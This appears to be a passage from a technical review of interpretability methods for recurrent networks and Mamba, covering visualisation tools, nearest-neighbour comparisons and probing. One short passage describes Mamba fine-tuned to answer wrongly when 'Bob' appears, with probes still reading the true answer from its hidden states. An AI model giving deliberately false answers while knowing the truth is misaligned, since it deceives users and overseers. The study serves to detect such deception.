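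The comparison is imperfect because RNNVis measures different quantities in the two networks. It measures changes in the simple network's hidden state, which always lies between −1 and 1, and in the LSTM's cell state, which has no such limits. A change of 0.2 may be large for one unit and trivial for another, so dividing each change by the unit's usual range would give a fairer comparison. The evidence also comes from one trained network of each type.

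The results for the GRU are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Ming and colleagues report that its responses were closer in shape and range to the LSTM's than to the simple network's, and suggest that this may explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. In their own experiment, though, the GRU performed much more like the simple network. Its test perplexity was 116.4, compared with 119.9 for the simple network and 93.5 for the LSTM with the same number of units.

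Karpathy and colleagues found that GRUs and LSTMs performed about equally well at predicting characters and clearly beat simple networks. They also compared the models by how often each pair predicted the same next character, which doesn't require matching units between models. In the resulting t-SNE plot, the simple networks formed their own cluster, while the GRUs and LSTMs made similar predictions.

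### A sentiment model with missing words

Ming and colleagues used RNNVis to examine a sentiment classifier. They took 20,000 short reviews from Yelp, a site for rating businesses, and labelled those with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. They trained a GRU with 50 units on 80% of the reviews, and it reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set. When they set RNNVis to produce two clusters, one contained negative words such as "never" and "not", and the other contained positive words such as "love" and "awesome".

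The tool also showed an effect of context. In "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful", the word "though" pushed one group of units strongly towards the negative side. When the clauses were swapped, the same word had a much smaller effect. The embedding of "though" was identical in both sentences, so the difference must come from what the network had already read. This demonstrates memory more clearly than the word clusters do, although it is only one pair of sentences.

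One researcher then noticed that common negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display. The team checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. They balanced the classes by repeating negative reviews and retrained the model. "Bad", "worst" and "rude" now appeared in the negative cluster, and test accuracy rose to 91.91%.

On a test set of about 2,000 reviews, a gain of 3.3 percentage points is too large to be sampling error. But the paper doesn't say whether the team balanced the data before or after setting aside the test reviews. If before, copies of the same review could appear in both training and testing, which would inflate the new score. The original imbalance also affects how to interpret the first score, since always answering "positive" would have been right about 75% of the time. The team could have found the imbalance by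 counting the labels, without any plot, but the missing words gave them a reason to check.

Ming and colleagues evaluated RNNVis by interviewing two machine-learning researchers and two graduate students. After an introduction to the tool, each explored the original and the rebalanced sentiment models and guessed which one performed better. All four were right, but four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16. They also said they could understand the display, although one had at first mistaken the groups of units for different layers of the network. The researchers in the earlier case studies were co-authors of the paper, so these four interviews are the only independent evidence on whether people can use RNNVis to judge a model.

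## Comparing the neighbours of hidden states and word embeddings

Noun phrases and verb phrases activate different units in an LSTM, but the embeddings of the same words might separate the two kinds of phrase just as well. One way to check is to find which words have similar hidden states and which have similar embeddings, then compare the results. Each vector is compared only with others of its kind, so hidden states and embeddings can have different coordinates or numbers of dimensions.

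### Elman's tree of averaged states

Elman was the first to group words by their hidden states in this way. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. Elman trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word. Each input word was a vector with a single 1, in a different position for each word, so all the inputs were equally far apart and contained no information about grammar or meaning.

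After training, Elman ran the text through the network again and saved the hidden state at every word, about 27,000 vectors. Averaging the states for each word gave one vector for each of the 29 words. Hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest items or groups, arranged these vectors in a tree. The main split was between verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with the animate nouns divided further into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns into food and breakable objects.

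These groups must come from the order of words in the text, since the inputs were all equally different, but they need not come from the recurrent memory. Multiplying an input with a single 1 by the weight matrix V picks out one column of V, a learned vector that acts as the word's embedding. These columns might contain the same groups, but Elman did not cluster them.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that averaging can also produce groups without any learning. In these sentences, "bread" and "cookie" both tend to follow "eat". Even an untrained network would therefore hold similar traces of earlier words after reading either word, and averaging over many sentences cancels most other differences.

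In response, Elman clustered all the individual states. Every state fell into the branch of its own word, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same. The states of an untrained network might well group by word too, because the current input changes the state directly. The upper branches depend on distances between whole groups of states, so the shared traces can still affect them. Clustering the states of an untrained network would have been a better control.

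In another experiment, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", throughout a fresh text and ran the trained network on it without further training. The average hidden state for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so this position must come from the surrounding words.

Averaging a word's hidden states discards the differences between its occurrences. In the tree of individual states, occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, and those at the end grouped according to the words before them. Occurrences of "girl" followed the same pattern. A fixed embedding cannot represent these differences, so averaging removes much of what a hidden state adds to the embedding.

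Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment and got worse clusters, with nouns and verbs poorly separated. Their network's prediction error was also higher, at 0.2 compared with Elman's 0.05. They suspected their input coding, which used one unit per word, but Elman's paper describes the same coding. The clusters improved considerably when they averaged the states by the next word instead of the current one. Averaging the change in the state at each word, as RNNVis later did, worked about as well.

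Chater and Conkey then clustered the words without the network, using the probabilities of the words that follow them in the text. The result was very similar to the tree from their network's averaged states. Elman's clusters are therefore good evidence that his network learned the statistics of the text, but any successful next-word model has to learn those statistics, with or without a recurrent memory.

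### Average states and human judgements

Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Representation of Word Meaning in the Intermediate Projection Layer*, averaged hidden states from a large LSTM language model. For each word they sampled 100 sentences and recorded 1,024 numbers from the first LSTM layer. They averaged the states just after the model had read the word and, separately, the states just before it.

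They then compared the cosines between these averages with human ratings of word similarity. The correlation was 0.30 for the states after the word and 0.21 for the states before it. The model had not yet read the word in the second case, so that correlation must come from the context. In a second test, properties of an object, such as being green, were easier to predict from the states before the noun than from those after it. In a third, both sets of states matched brain recordings for 60 nouns better than chance, and the states before the noun did slightly better on one of the two types of recording.

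Derby and colleagues' own results are evidence against their assumption that the effects of context average out over 100 sentences. If a word tends to follow similar words, averaging preserves what its contexts have in common, as it did for "zog".

The model's embeddings match human judgements much better. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2020), in *Analysing Word Representation in the Input and Output Layers*, tested the same language model on the same kind of similarity ratings. The correlation was 0.73 for the input embeddings and 0.77 for the output embeddings. They also searched for the final hidden state that would give each word the highest probability. These artificial states reached 0.79, but they are derived from the output embeddings, and there may be no real sentence that produces them.

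Part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.73 may arise because all the states share a component, which raises their cosines. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves two opposite vectors with a cosine of −1. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, subtract the mean for this reason. For each of 5,000 nouns, they average the states over 50 sentences and count how many of the noun's neighbours are also its neighbours in FastText, a ready-made table of word vectors. But all eight of their models are transformers, and averaging again removes the differences between contexts.

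### Two lists of ten neighbours

Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, kept every occurrence of a word separate. They trained a recurrent model and a transformer to translate English into German, and another pair to translate German into English, using data from the WMT15 translation competition. Each model then translated 100,000 sentences kept out of its training data. Ghader and Monz recorded the hidden states of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence.

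The recurrent encoder had two LSTM layers that read the sentence from left to right and two that read it from right to left. Joining the outputs of the two directions gave a hidden state of 1,024 numbers for each token. The transformer's hidden states and the embeddings in both models each had 512 numbers.

For each occurrence of a token, Ghader and Monz listed the ten hidden states with the highest cosine to its own. They made a second list of ten from the model's embedding table. If N_H(i, j) is the hidden-state list for the token at position j of sentence i, and N_E(w) is the embedding list for that token w, then

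overlap = |N_H(i, j) ∩ N_E(w)| / |N_H(i, j)|

If three of the ten hidden-state neighbours are also in the embedding list, the overlap is 30%. Rotating the embedding table does not change this number, but stretching one of its coordinates can change the embedding list, so the overlap still depends partly on the arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Ghader and Monz also counted how many hidden-state neighbours were directly related to the word in WordNet, a database of synonyms, antonyms and more general or specific terms, or in GermaNet, its German counterpart. Finally, they compared sentence structure by measuring how closely the parse tree of the smallest phrase around each word matched the parse trees of the smallest phrases around its neighbours.

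| Measure | Recurrent, English to German | Transformer, English to German | Recurrent, German to English | Transformer, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with embedding neighbours | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Neighbours related in WordNet or GermaNet | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Parse-tree similarity | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

On average, about two of the ten neighbours of a recurrent state also appeared in the embedding list, compared with three or four for the transformer. The difference was largest for nouns, with an overlap in English of 14% for the recurrent model and 38% for the transformer. Adverbs were an exception, with a higher overlap in the recurrent model (36% against 33% in English, and 48% against 38% in German).

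The WordNet results support the same conclusion, with the advantage that both models are compared against the same lists rather than each against its own embedding table. However, the German figure of 51% is puzzling. Coverage in that model was 60% for adjectives, 48% for verbs, 28% for nouns and 23% for adverbs. If the total includes only these four classes, nouns can make up at most 28% of the words, which seems low for German.

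Ghader and Monz conclude that the recurrent model uses more of its capacity for syntax and the transformer uses more for word meaning. The parse trees give some support for this in English, but the difference of 0.01 in German is negligible. The transformers also translated better, by 1.3 to 2.3 points on BLEU, a standard measure of agreement with human translations, so the differences between the neighbour lists may partly reflect the quality of the models.

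Ghader and Monz also do not explain how they count repetitions of a word when they compute the overlap. Each neighbour of a hidden state is a particular occurrence of a word, so it can be another occurrence of the same word. In one of the paper's examples, a state for "shots" has "shots" again as its first and tenth neighbours. If a word is excluded from its own list of embedding neighbours, such repetitions lower the overlap, even though they show that the state preserves the word's identity well.

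### The decline along the sentence

In the recurrent model, the overlap rose over the first few positions in a sentence and fell from about the fifth position onwards. WordNet coverage followed the same pattern. The transformer showed no such decline on the same sentences, so the text alone cannot explain the recurrent model's decline.

Ghader and Monz then examined the two reading directions separately. The overlap was 12% for the forward layers, which read from left to right, and 24% for the backward layers. WordNet coverage was 18% for the forward layers and 29% for the backward layers. The forward overlap declined along the sentence, while the backward overlap stayed almost constant after the first few words. Ghader and Monz suggest that the forward layers collect more context as they move through the sentence and so keep less of the current word's embedding.

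This explanation is incomplete. The backward layers read from the end of the sentence, so they have the least context there and their overlap should rise towards the end. Averaging over sentences of different lengths may partly explain the flat curve. Position 10 is the end of a ten-word sentence but an early point in a fifty-word one, so the amount of text that the backward layers have read varies widely at each position. Plotting their overlap by distance from the end would be a better test.

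The amount of context also does not explain why the backward overlap is twice as high, since both directions read the same number of words on average over a whole sentence. The difference may come from word order or the way the decoder uses the two halves of the state, but the experiment does not distinguish between these.

### Why overlap is not a share of information

A hidden state can contain a word's entire embedding and still have completely different neighbours, so the 18% and 24% don't show how much of the information in the hidden states the embeddings already capture, although Ghader and Monz describe them that way.

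Suppose that each hidden state consists of a two-number embedding followed by two larger numbers for the context. "Cat" has the embedding (1, 0), "dog" has (0.98, 0.2) and "tax" has (0, 1). If "cat" and "tax" occur in one context and "dog" in another, their hidden states might be

| Word | Embedding | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 3, 0) |
| dog | (0.98, 0.2) | (0.98, 0.2, 0, 3) |
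| tax | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 3, 0) |

The nearest embedding to that of "cat" is that of "dog", with a cosine of 0.98. The nearest hidden state to that of "cat" is that of "tax", with a cosine of 0.9, compared with about 0.1 for "dog". The overlap for the single nearest neighbour is therefore zero, even though the first two numbers of each hidden state give the exact embedding. Low overlap means that the embedding does not dominate the distances between hidden states, but the states may still contain all of its information.

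The cut-off at ten also affects the overlap. If a state's ten nearest neighbours rank eleventh to twentieth in the embedding list, the overlap is zero even though the two spaces are largely similar.

Still, 18% is far more than chance. Two random lists of ten from a vocabulary of V tokens share, on average, a fraction 10/V of their entries. Ghader and Monz built their vocabulary with 32,000 merges of word pieces, so chance is roughly 0.03%. They only used tokens that occurred between 10 and 2,000 times, but even with 10,000 candidates chance would be 0.1%. The embedding clearly affects which states are neighbours. An untrained network would be a more demanding baseline than random lists, because its states also depend on the embeddings.

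The comparison with the transformer does not isolate the effect of recurrence either. Like Mamba, a transformer has residual connections, which give the embedding a direct path to the top layer. Ghader and Monz left these connections out of the recurrent model because earlier work had found that they hurt performance in recurrent encoders, so the embedding could reach the final hidden state only through the weights and gates of the LSTM layers. Ghader and Monz suggest that the transformer's path is simpler because it lacks recurrence, but the residual connections could account for much of the difference. A recurrent encoder with residual connections would have been a useful third model.

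### Neighbour lists in Mamba

Mamba is recurrent and also has residual connections, so its neighbour lists bear on this question. Recent studies compare the lists of two models with each other instead of comparing hidden states with embeddings. For a set D of inputs and two layers f and g, which may belong to different models, they compute

mutual overlap = (1 / (k|D|)) Σ |N_f(x) ∩ N_g(x)|

where the sum runs over all inputs x in D, and N_f(x) and N_g(x) are the k nearest neighbours of x in each layer.

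Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, applied this measure to 24 transformers with 2,048 web texts. In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours of a text about ice climbing. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.05 texts on average. Layer 30 of the Llama model shared none of its ten neighbours with layer 10 of the same model, but six with layer 40 of Gemma. The neighbours change with depth in a similar way in both models, so comparing one layer with the embeddings shows the neighbours at only one depth. High overlap can also have a trivial cause, as many of the shared neighbours in the earlier layers were texts that ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter.

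*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) extended the method to Mamba. It compared Mamba-1.4B with Pythia-1.4B, a transformer that splits text into the same tokens, using 10,000 tokens and ten neighbours for each. The two models' neighbour lists had high overlap at matching depths, and Pythia's lists already matched Mamba's after about 4% of Pythia's training.

This result fits the idea that residual connections explain much of the difference between Ghader and Monz's two encoders, because a recurrent model with residual connections has neighbours similar to a transformer's. The evidence is indirect, because both models predict the next token instead of translating, and the agreement between them does not measure how close either model's hidden states are to its word embeddings. Some of the agreement may also come from both models grouping occurrences of the same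 token.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz state that global linear transformations do not affect the measure. This holds for rotations and uniform scaling but not for every invertible map, as Cain's experiments showed.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found a larger difference between Mamba and transformers. They gave 160 short texts to Mamba-1.4B and four transformers, averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens, and checked whether each text had the same nearest neighbour in two models. At the final layer, the neighbour was the same for an average of 23.0% of the texts in pairs that included Mamba and 38.8% in pairs of transformers. On a second set of texts, the figures were 30.6% and 47.4%. Chance agreement was 0.6%, and none of 2,000 random shuffles of the texts reached the average agreement across all pairs.

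The gap shrank to at most 1.4 percentage points three quarters of the way through the models. In the last layer, the neighbour lists of three of the transformers changed substantially and in similar ways, while Mamba's changed much less. Gabriel and colleagues do not know why. Agreement was also high at the embedding layer, but they discount this because texts with the same words have similar average embeddings in any model.

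Two features of the method may make Mamba look more different than it is. The first is averaging over tokens, which separated the types of text less well in Mamba than using the last token did. The second is the use of cosines. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted a linear map between each pair of models and used it to find the matching text, Mamba's pairs were no longer the weakest. The most accurate map, at 97%, was between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2.

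Both studies of Mamba use the residual stream, so neither compares neighbours in the recurrent state that carries the model's memory from token to token. Cosine similarity would be questionable for that comparison, because the coordinates of the recurrent state are even less constrained than those of an LSTM's hidden state.

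## Training a probe to turn each internal vector into a prediction

A probe can directly test how much of a word's embedding a hidden state still contains, which neighbour lists cannot show. The researcher freezes the network, records its internal vectors while it processes a text, and trains a small model, the probe, to predict something from them, such as a word's part of speech or the next word. If two kinds of vector cannot be compared directly, the researcher can train a probe on each to predict the same thing and compare the predictions.

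The usual choice is a linear probe:

p = softmax(A v + b)

Here v is the internal vector and p contains a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the matrix A and the constants b. The choice of coordinates, which made the cosine arbitrary, does not in principle affect the probe's predictions. If we replace every v with R v for some invertible matrix R, a probe with A R⁻¹ in place of A makes the same predictions. The two kinds of vector can also have different numbers of coordinates.

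### Early probes for grammar and arithmetic

Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, probed 64-unit LSTM language models in up to 16 languages. They trained separate linear probes on the hidden state, the cell state and each of the three gates to predict grammatical properties of the current word, such as its part of speech, case or gender. The input and forget gates generally gave the best results and the cell state the worst. However, only the cell state had units that closely followed a simpler property, the number of words read so far.

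The probes on the gates may have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with memory. A gate's value depends directly on the embedding of the current word, and most words almost always have the same part of speech. The cell state mixes the current word with older content, which makes the current word harder to pick out. A probe on the embeddings would have shown how much of the accuracy came from the word alone, but Qian and colleagues did not include one.

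They also used probes to predict the part of speech of neighbouring words. The probes had some success with the previous word, which could be a sign of memory, but also with the next word, which the model had not yet processed. Grammar makes both parts of speech partly predictable from the current word. For instance, a noun or an adjective is likely after "the".

Arithmetic allows a cleaner test, because the researcher can calculate exactly what a network should be storing at each step. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a GRU with 15 units to read bracketed sums one symbol at a time and output the answer. They considered a recursive strategy, which works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results, and a cumulative strategy, which keeps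 one running total and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the inner bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they call diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden state. They tested the probes on 5,000 sums of nine numbers, longer than any the GRU was trained on. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The probe that predicted whether to add or subtract was right 93% of the time on sums of this length.

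The GRU's strategy therefore resembles a running total, but imperfectly. The predicted total changed a little at every symbol, while the true total changes only at numbers. The probes also did poorly on sums whose brackets all close at the end, such as (5 − (2 − (3 − 7))), although these should be easy for the cumulative strategy because it never has to return to an earlier sign. The correlation of 0.52 is weak evidence that the GRU stores any recursive results, since the two strategies' values agree at the start and end of every sum.

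### Seventeen kinds of vector and one target

In *Visualizing RNN States with Predictive Semantic Encodings*, Sawatzky, Bergner and Popowich applied the idea to every vector in an LSTM language model. Earlier visual tools had mostly shown one kind of vector at a time. The researchers wanted users to be able to follow a prediction as it formed between the input and the output, so they trained every probe to predict the next word.

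The model had two layers of 300 units. The probes covered 17 kinds of vector: the word embedding and the following eight from each layer.

| Vector | Formula | Range of each number |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate, input gate, output gate | f_t, i_t, o_t | 0 to 1 |
| Candidate content | g_t | −1 to 1 |
| Long-term memory | f_t ⊙ c_(t-1) | no fixed limit |
| Short-term memory | i_t ⊙ g_t | −1 to 1 |
| Cell state | c_t, the sum of the two memories | no fixed limit |
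| Hidden state | h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t) | −1 to 1 |

The team trained a separate linear probe for each kind of vector after the language model was finished. The probes had about 20 million training pairs in all, or roughly 1.2 million each. A probe with 300 inputs and 14,787 outputs, one for each word in the vocabulary, has about 4.4 million weights.

The tool draws each prediction as a small bar chart of the most likely words, coloured by part of speech. A rectangle beside the chart has the colour of the most likely part of speech, based on the top 10% of the vocabulary. The rectangle is strongly coloured if one part of speech dominates and nearly white if the probabilities are spread evenly.

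The main example is the sentence "we stand in solidarity," she emphasized. After the closing quotation mark, the model predicts a noun or a verb. Most of the second layer's vectors weakly predict the same, but its long-term memory and cell state predict function words such as "the". The hidden state, which the output gate produces from the cell state, predicts nouns and verbs again. After "she", nearly all the vectors predict a verb. The long-term memory still weakly predicts a noun, but the short-term memory predicts a verb, and so does their sum, the cell state.

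Sawatzky and colleagues interpret this last step as new content overriding old content. The pictures are suggestive, but the three vectors have three different probes, so a change of colour can come from the probe as well as from the vector. A single probe for all three would avoid this problem. Since the cell state is the sum of the two memories, its scores before the constants would be the sum of theirs:

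A c_t = A (f_t ⊙ c_(t-1)) + A (i_t ⊙ g_t)

The user could then see exactly how much each memory contributed to the score for "emphasized".

The same method can measure what the memory adds to the embedding. The probe on the embedding predicts the same distribution after every occurrence of "she", so it cannot do better than the best prediction from the current word alone. If a probe on the hidden state does better than this limit, the improvement must come from earlier words. The probe on the second layer's hidden state reached a perplexity of 70, the lowest of the 17 probes.

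The language model itself reached 66.5 by applying a matrix of the same shape to the same vector. A perfectly trained probe could have learned that matrix, so the difference of about 5% measures how well the probe's training worked in the easiest case.

### A cell state that predicts worse than guessing

The probes on the second layer's long-term memory and cell state did badly. Sawatzky and colleagues describe their perplexities as several orders of magnitude larger than all the others, which puts them far off the plot, since it stops at 400. They explain that the cell carries information across time, so it is a poor guide to the next word until the output gate has selected the relevant part.

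Missing information cannot explain perplexities this high. If a vector contained nothing about the next word, the best probe would set A to zero and use b to match how often each word occurs. Its perplexity would be well below 14,787, the value for a uniform guess, because a few common words make up much of any text. A perplexity above 14,787 means that the probe gives very low probabilities to some of the words that come next. A few extreme errors can cause this. If a probe with a perplexity of 400 instead gave one word in a hundred a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, its perplexity would rise to about 56,000.

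A badly fitted probe is therefore part of the explanation. One possible cause of the bad fit is that the long-term memory and the cell state are the only two of the eight vectors in the table without a fixed range. A cell can grow by up to 1 at each step, so it could reach 20 after 20 words. In plain gradient descent, the effect of one training step on a score grows with the square of the input, so an input of 20 moves the score 400 times as far as an input of 1. Large inputs can easily make training unstable, and an unusually large value in the test text can produce an extreme prediction. But the first layer's cell state has no fixed range either and did much better, so this explanation works only if the second layer's cells reach larger values.

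The cell state must also contain some of the information used for the final prediction. The output gate is always positive and tanh preserves signs, so every number in the hidden state has the same sign as the corresponding number in the cell state. A linear probe on the cell state can only partly use these signs, because it applies neither the tanh nor the gate.

A fairer test would rescale each unit to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training, add a probe on tanh(c), and report the perplexity of word frequencies as a baseline. If the cell state still came last, that would support Sawatzky and colleagues' explanation much better than the present figures do.

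Other probes have made accurate predictions from the cell state. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how a two-layer LSTM with 650 units per layer makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the dog chases" and "the dogs chase". They trained linear-style classifiers to predict from each vector whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb form, accuracy was 91% for the second layer's cell state, 90% for its hidden state, and 86% or 87% for the gates. The network has to keep the subject's number for several words, but in this model the cell state had no clear advantage in storing it.

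### Has the probe learned the task itself?

A probe can also label parts of speech with high accuracy even if the network represents nothing about grammar. If an internal vector identifies the current word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "the" a determiner.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag every time the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

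They tested probes on ELMo, a language model with LSTM layers that read in both directions. The multi-layer probes had one hidden layer.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multi-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multi-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger probe was more accurate by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, did not reliably help, but making the hidden layer very small did.

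Control tasks can also change how vectors compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but more selective on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The same could be true of the gates that did so well in Qian and colleagues' experiments. Qian and colleagues split their data by occurrence, so most words in the test set had probably appeared in training too.

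One weakness of this method is that selectivity depends on the vector as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word, so any vector that identifies the word already determines the tag. Word embeddings identify the word perfectly and will therefore tend to give low selectivity with any probe.

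Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on two transformers to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will let the model recover the answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes for the main results score higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A similar control would suit recurrent networks, since some of their units track position.

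### Information that is readable but may not be used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. Hupkes and colleagues raise this problem for complex probes in particular. The output layer reads the hidden state through a matrix, so a linear probe on that state resembles what the network itself can do. Gates act through a multiplication and a nonlinear function, which is a reason to use a more complex probe, but such a probe may compute features that the network never does.

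Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether their LSTM uses the information that the probes extract. They first trained a separate probe at each position between subject and verb and tested it at all the others. The probes trained on the words in between mostly worked at one another's positions, but those trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly at other positions. The network thus seems to store the subject's number in one form at the noun and in another over the words that follow, until the verb. A single probe for all positions could miss part of this information.

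The test sentences contained a misleading noun of the opposite number, as in "the dog near the cats". In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were less accurate at the subject, even before the misleading noun appeared. After that noun, their accuracy fell below 50%. Below-chance accuracy on a two-way choice suggests that the state now tends to hold the number of the wrong noun, though Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the information is gone.

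They then trained a probe to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's hidden and cell states. At the subject, they changed both states slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error, and the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests" before the change, but gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability after it. Across the test set, the share of correct verb forms rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, with little effect on the perplexity of ordinary text.

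That test set has only 41 sentences, so the gain is about three sentences. A second set replaces their words with random ones of the same grammatical type, giving 369 nonsense sentences. The share rose from 70.7% to 75.6% on this set, a gain of about 18 sentences. This is better evidence that the LSTM uses the direction found by the probe. Changing the states by the same amount in a random direction would have been a useful control.

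### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In models with a residual stream, probes for the next word can also reuse the model's own output matrix. If r_ℓ is the residual stream after ℓ blocks, the final scores are

scores = U N(r_ℓ + all later updates)

where N is a step that normalises the vector's scale. The logit lens leaves out the later updates:

logit lens = U N(r_ℓ)

It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that block. It has no trained parameters, so it cannot learn the task itself, but it assumes that the middle of the network uses the same coordinates as the end. The tuned lens drops this assumption by adding a learned matrix and constants for each block:

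tuned lens = U N(A_ℓ r_ℓ + b_ℓ)

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, whereas Sawatzky and colleagues trained their probes to predict the word that actually came next.

Both lenses were designed for transformers. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried them on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4, another modern recurrent model. As in transformers, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

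In the early layers, Mamba's logit lens did much worse than RWKV's. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to tied embeddings. In a tied model, the residual stream starts as a row of the output matrix, so the lens at first returns the word the model has just read, which is seldom the next word. The tuned lens also returned input words in the early layers of a small Mamba. Tying explains this less well, because the tuned lens's learned matrix could in principle have moved the vector away from the input word.

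The same study shows that probes can read information from a model's hidden states even when that information does not determine its output. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and right ones when it mentioned "Alice". They trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The probes trained with logistic regression recovered the true answer with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.69 in a transformer of similar size.

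All these lenses and probes take the residual stream as input. Paulo and colleagues left reading the recurrent state to future work, but they showed that changing it affects the text the model writes. They recorded RWKV's state after an instruction to use French and after one to write in English. They then added half the difference to the state just before the model answered a request for a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French.

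### Probing Mamba's recurrent state

In November 2026, researchers still had not settled how recurrent states store information, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Wang and Reid read words from Mamba's states with a lens built from derivatives, and other researchers have trained decoders and probes on those states.

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole passage from Mamba's final state. They copied that state into a second Mamba and trained the second model to reproduce the passage. They scored the result by its overlap with the original, where 100 is a perfect match. With the smallest model (130 million parameters), the score fell from 98.6 for passages of 4 tokens to 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256.

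The reconstructions left out numbers more often than anything else. In news text, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers, and the largest model's omitted 22.7%. For passages of 256 random numbers, the smallest model's score was only 0.5. Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba loses numbers because each particular number is rare in its training data.

The decoder may account for part of this pattern. It is a language model, so it can often restore a missing "the" from grammar alone, but it cannot guess a phone number. Easily guessed words will therefore seem better remembered. In line with this, passages that were harder for Mamba to predict also lost more tokens. Giving the decoder the state from a different passage would show how much it can reconstruct by guessing. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that decoder errors and missing information are hard to separate.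 They argue that their method reproduces known results, such as worse recall of longer texts, but a decoder that makes more mistakes on longer passages would also produce that result.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) used linear probes to study Mamba's difficulty finding one entry in a long list, which persists even if the prompt names the entry before the list begins. In that case the state needs to hold only one entry, so the usual explanation, that the state is too small to hold the list, doesn't seem to apply. They gave lists of names and professions to two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained a probe on each layer's state to predict which of 20 professions belonged to the requested name.

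Each state has 1,048,576 numbers, so each probe has about 21 million weights. Yarden and colleagues rescaled every number by its mean and standard deviation before training, a step that might have helped with the LSTM's cell state. They also tested on new prompts, so memorising the training lists could not raise the score. When they put the word "target" before the requested entry, the profession became easier to read from the state and appeared at earlier layers. The models' own accuracy on a similar task with phone numbers also rose, and one model's accuracy on long lists more than doubled.

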